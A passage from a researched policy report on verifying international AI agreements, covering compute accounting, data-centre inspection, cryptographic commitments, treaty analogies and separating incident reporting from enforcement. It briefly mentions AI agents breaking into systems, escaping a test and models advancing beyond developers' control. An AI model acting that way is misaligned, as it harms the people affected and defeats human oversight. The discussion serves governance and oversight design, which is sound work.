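| Starting point | An event | A rule |
| Evidence | Reports from companies, victims and outsiders; logs of what an agent did | Chip records, data-centre inspections, model evaluations, whistleblowers |
| Staff | Investigators and security engineers | Inspectors, chip specialists and people who can test models |
| Places to cover | Anywhere an agent can do harm | Every cluster of chips large enough to break the rule, declared or not |
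| Meaning of silence | Very little | Compliance, if the coverage is good enough |

The last row matters most to a government deciding whether to restrain its own companies. It wants to know that its rivals have restrained theirs, and a year without incident reports from a rival is almost no evidence that the rival has done so.

### What inspectors could measure

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors check the computing a developer has declared, to see whether a model came from the training run described and whether it passes the agreed tests. They also look for undeclared computing, in both known and hidden data centres. Before 1991, nuclear inspectors in Iraq competently checked the activities that had been declared but missed the undeclared ones.

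Simple accounting can show that a company has left computing work out of its declaration. An Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips working for a little over three months. Suppose inspectors count 50,000 such chips in a data centre, and power meters show that all of them were busy for 100 days, a total of 5 million chip-days. If the company's declared work accounts for only 2 million, the other 3 million would be enough for a run above the limit. Although the chips may have been serving customers rather than training a forbidden model, the gap proves that the declaration was incomplete, and a treaty can make that a breach in its own right.

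A lower limit makes the accounting harder. Scher and colleagues would begin their ban at 10²⁴ operations. At that limit, 300 chips could finish the run in the same three months, but Baker and colleagues worked out their methods for projects that use thousands. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues would not let anyone keep more than 16 H100s outside a supervised facility, since 16 chips would need about five years to finish the run.

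Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle be sufficient on its own, so using several would provide backup if one failed.

| Layer | What it would measure or collect | Maturity in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Traces of what each chip has computed | Some versions are common, but technical and security problems remain |
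| Network taps | Data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Engineers could fit them to existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors near the chips | Power use and similar signals, to test whether the declared work adds up | Engineers could fit them to existing data centres, but still have to solve technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential disclosures by staff | Ready to use, effectiveness unclear |
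| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Ample precedent, effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Information from human sources, intercepted signals and computer networks | In use for other treaties, but hard for third parties to check |

The layers that depend on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues think the technical layers need much more research before they can withstand a state determined to cheat.

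Governments also have to be confident that inspectors won't take their secrets or their companies' secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scheme that would work roughly as follows.

1. Both sides inspect the hardware in the developer's data centre and then keep it under continuous watch.
2. While the chips work, the equipment produces cryptographic commitments, short strings of characters that fix what the code, data and model were without revealing them.
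3. The developer later supplies the actual files to a neutral data centre, which the two sides have built together and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments, and run the agreed tests on them.
5. The results leave the building, and the files stay secret.

The commitments could come from "confidential computing" features that some leading chips already have, or from new equipment in the network. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. Adding new functions to the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign them and customers would have to replace their old ones.

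They also estimate which agreements states could verify in 2025, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
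| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

The third row gives a reason to doubt that monitoring is the easy stage. States can already share what they know about a danger. But a promise to look for emergencies in one's own data centres and deal with them is a rule like any other, so an incident agreement that includes one may need its own verification. Harack and colleagues are less confident that states could ever verify such a promise than that they could verify limits on training.

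Such estimates deserve some caution. Harack and colleagues' "yes" is fairly robust on the technical side because they deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to spread a training run across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. But as they acknowledge, it depends on governments wanting the system. Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about rules for data centres, though Miles Brundage contributed to both reports, so their agreement is not entirely independent.

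*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as "currently deployable". Both this rating and the earlier "no" for 2025 can be right, because inspectors can count the chips but cannot see what they are computing. The same paper cites a judgement that the most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits with hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. Inspections also take a lot of labour, and nobody can inspect all the time.

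Verification may develop from export controls sooner than from incident reports. The American government restricts exports of advanced chips, so it has a reason to find out where they end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) treats visits to the buyer's data centre as an established method, video inspections as nearly established, and audits of how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer as novel. It argues that governments could test these methods on exports now and use them for international agreements later. That would give inspectors practice, but only at other countries' data centres. China would probably not accept a treaty unless somebody also inspected American data centres.

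The five years in Harack and colleagues' estimate begin only when governments start to pay for this research. Supporters of monitoring first who expect to add limits on training later therefore have a reason to fund verification now, even if they don't want inspectors to use it until years later.

### Oil discharges and ballast tanks

Better instruments solve only part of the problem, because some rules are much easier to check than others. In *Regime Design Matters* (1994), the political scientist Ronald Mitchell showed how large the difference can be by studying the oil tanker treaties that Downs and colleagues also discuss.

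One group of rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. By the late 1970s, a tanker under way could discharge at most 60 litres per mile and, over a whole voyage, at most one part in 15,000 of its cargo capacity. Many tanker crews broke these limits. To prove a violation, somebody had to spot the slick, connect it to a particular ship and show that it exceeded the limit. The country whose flag the ship flew then had to be willing to prosecute.

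The later rules required separate tanks, which inspectors could see in port, to keep oil from mixing with ballast, the seawater that steadies an empty ship. By the early 1990s, nearly all the tankers in Mitchell's figures had the required equipment, although it was expensive. The discharge limits and the equipment rules applied to the same countries over the same period, so Mitchell could attribute most of the difference in compliance to the rules themselves.

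Another advantage, besides visibility, was that many violations never became possible. An owner who wanted an illegal tanker had to find a shipyard to build it, an insurer to cover it and a classification society (a private body that certifies ships) to approve it, and also risked detention in port.

What monitoring can prove depends on the rule. Logs cannot settle whether a company has complied with a treaty that obliges developers to "train AI responsibly", however many logs there are. But if the treaty bans any cable between the computers used for dangerous tests and the public internet, an inspector can look for the cable. Such a ban might also have prevented some of the break-ins of 2026, and governments could enforce it without waiting for network taps or a neutral data centre.

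Limits on computing power attempt something similar. Belfield explains that governments regulate computing power as a proxy because they often discover what a model can do only after a company has trained it. Chips can be counted, and many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each controlled nuclear item. Chipmakers and builders of data centres could play the part that shipyards played for tankers.

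A computing limit is a less reliable proxy for danger than separate ballast tanks are for oil discharge. A tanker whose ballast water never touches oil has little reason to discharge any, but a model trained just below the limit may still be dangerous, and this becomes more likely each year as training grows more efficient. Baker and colleagues concede that inspectors might be very confident that a company followed a technical rule without anyone knowing whether the rule achieves its purpose. Diplomats may be tempted to choose the limit that is easiest to inspect, even if it doesn't address the danger they set out to prevent.

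### Amodei's proposals and the leaders' declarations

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the Security Council on 23 September to begin with narrow agreements. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons*, reports that Amodei named two main dangers that he considered serious enough for the Council: misuse by people such as bioterrorists, and models that advance beyond their developers' control.

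According to Xinhua, Amodei proposed three areas for cooperation:

1. Narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.
2. Systems that let states evaluate the capabilities of frontier AI and verify one another's commitments.
3. Common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, together with a notification system for incidents that matter to global security.

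Amodei listed verification separately from incident notices and did not present either as preparation for the other. That is sensible, but a narrow agreement is not necessarily easy to verify. A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons depends on what someone intends to do with an answer, and a vaccine researcher may ask the same question about a virus as someone developing a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention has had this problem for half a century with fermentation tanks, which can be used for either purpose.

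States could make such a ban easier to check by also requiring every developer to run an agreed test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and to fix any serious problem before releasing the model widely. Baker and colleagues use a rule much like this as an example. Inspectors could then check whether the developer ran the test, whether it tested the model it said it was testing, and what the result was. They still couldn't tell what a terrorist had typed into the model, so detecting that kind of misuse would still depend on incident reports and the police.

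Governments have also begun to list the two systems separately. Canada and 19 partners did so in their September joint call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked governments and regional organisations to share reports of serious incidents. In a separate point, they asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross agreed capability thresholds.

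On 9 November, nine heads of state or government and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, backed Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which calls for immediate results in incident reporting and verification. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories support rapid alerts, a common classification of incidents and confidential channels for whistleblowers, and they accept independent evaluation of models under the oversight of national authorities. They say less about who would check any of this across borders, and on incidents they promise only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

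### What carries over

An incident office would still give a later inspectorate a useful start. Governments that have agreed on what counts as a loss of control, or as unauthorised access, can use the same definitions in a treaty. They can also send inspection requests over the same encrypted channels they use for warnings. Officials who have spent three years handling companies' confidential files will have learned how to prevent leaks, which are a large part of what developers fear from inspectors.

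Logs carry over less completely from investigating incidents to inspecting training runs. An investigator of the Medicare breach needs a record of the agent's instructions and actions, while an inspector of training runs needs to know which chips ran which job and for how long. A company can keep excellent records of the first kind and none of the second, so legislators should specify both if they expect to use both. Similarly, a good security engineer can learn to inspect a data centre, but the office would also have to hire people who know how chips and power systems work.

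Incident reports can also give inspectors a reason to investigate. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a bank and shows abilities well beyond those of any model its developer has declared. The report would justify a visit, though it wouldn't prove a secret training run, since the developer may have found a more efficient method. An AI inspectorate that relied only on companies' declarations might go years without such a reason, as the IAEA did in Iraq before 1991.

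### Keeping reports apart from penalties

The strongest objection to joining the two systems applies again when reports are used this way. If a notice about a break-in can lead to an inspection and then a fine, companies' lawyers will advise them to send fewer notices and put less in them. The earlier calculation about reporting shows the same effect, since any penalty a company can expect from an honest report makes sending it less worthwhile.

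Governments can assign incident investigation and enforcement to separate bodies. International civil aviation has kept accident investigations separate for decades. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main aviation treaty, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, and states must keep it separate from any proceedings about blame or liability. American law also bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though courts can still hear the facts that its investigators recorded.

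That distinction would suit AI well. A company's candid account of what its engineers knew and which warnings they ignored would stay with the incident office, but the agent's logs would remain ordinary evidence that a regulator could demand under its own powers. Otherwise, a company could report a break-in and then claim that nobody was allowed to examine the computers involved.

One organisation can both receive incident reports and inspect for violations. The IAEA handles accident notices and weapons inspections in separate departments, and few people think a government that reports a leak is inviting a weapons inquiry. But an AI agency would deal with the same few companies in both roles, often about the same model, so it would have to work harder to convince them that it kept the roles apart. Separate staff and files would help, as would a legal ban on passing incident reports to inspectors.

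Anonymity would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. When NASA removes a pilot's name from a report, hundreds of thousands of pilots could have written it. Belfield expects governance of frontier AI to concentrate on five to ten large companies. An inspector who read that a newly released agent had escaped from a test in July could probably guess which company had sent the report. Companies would therefore have to rely on legal limits on how inspectors may use what they learn.

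Barring inspectors from seeing any incident reports would deprive them of useful leads. States could allow a few exceptions, published in advance, such as stolen model weights, a model that its developer cannot stop, or evidence of deliberate concealment. For all other incidents, inspectors would see only the alerts released to the public after urgent repairs. Inspectors would still miss some leads under this arrangement, and the exceptions would leave companies with less protection.

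Inspection and punishment also need to be kept separate. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification devices that double as enforcement tools, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. If a device that measures a data centre's work can also switch the data centre off, a government that agrees to be measured also gives somebody else the power to shut the data centre down. It may reasonably refuse the device, and inspectors would then lose the measurements.
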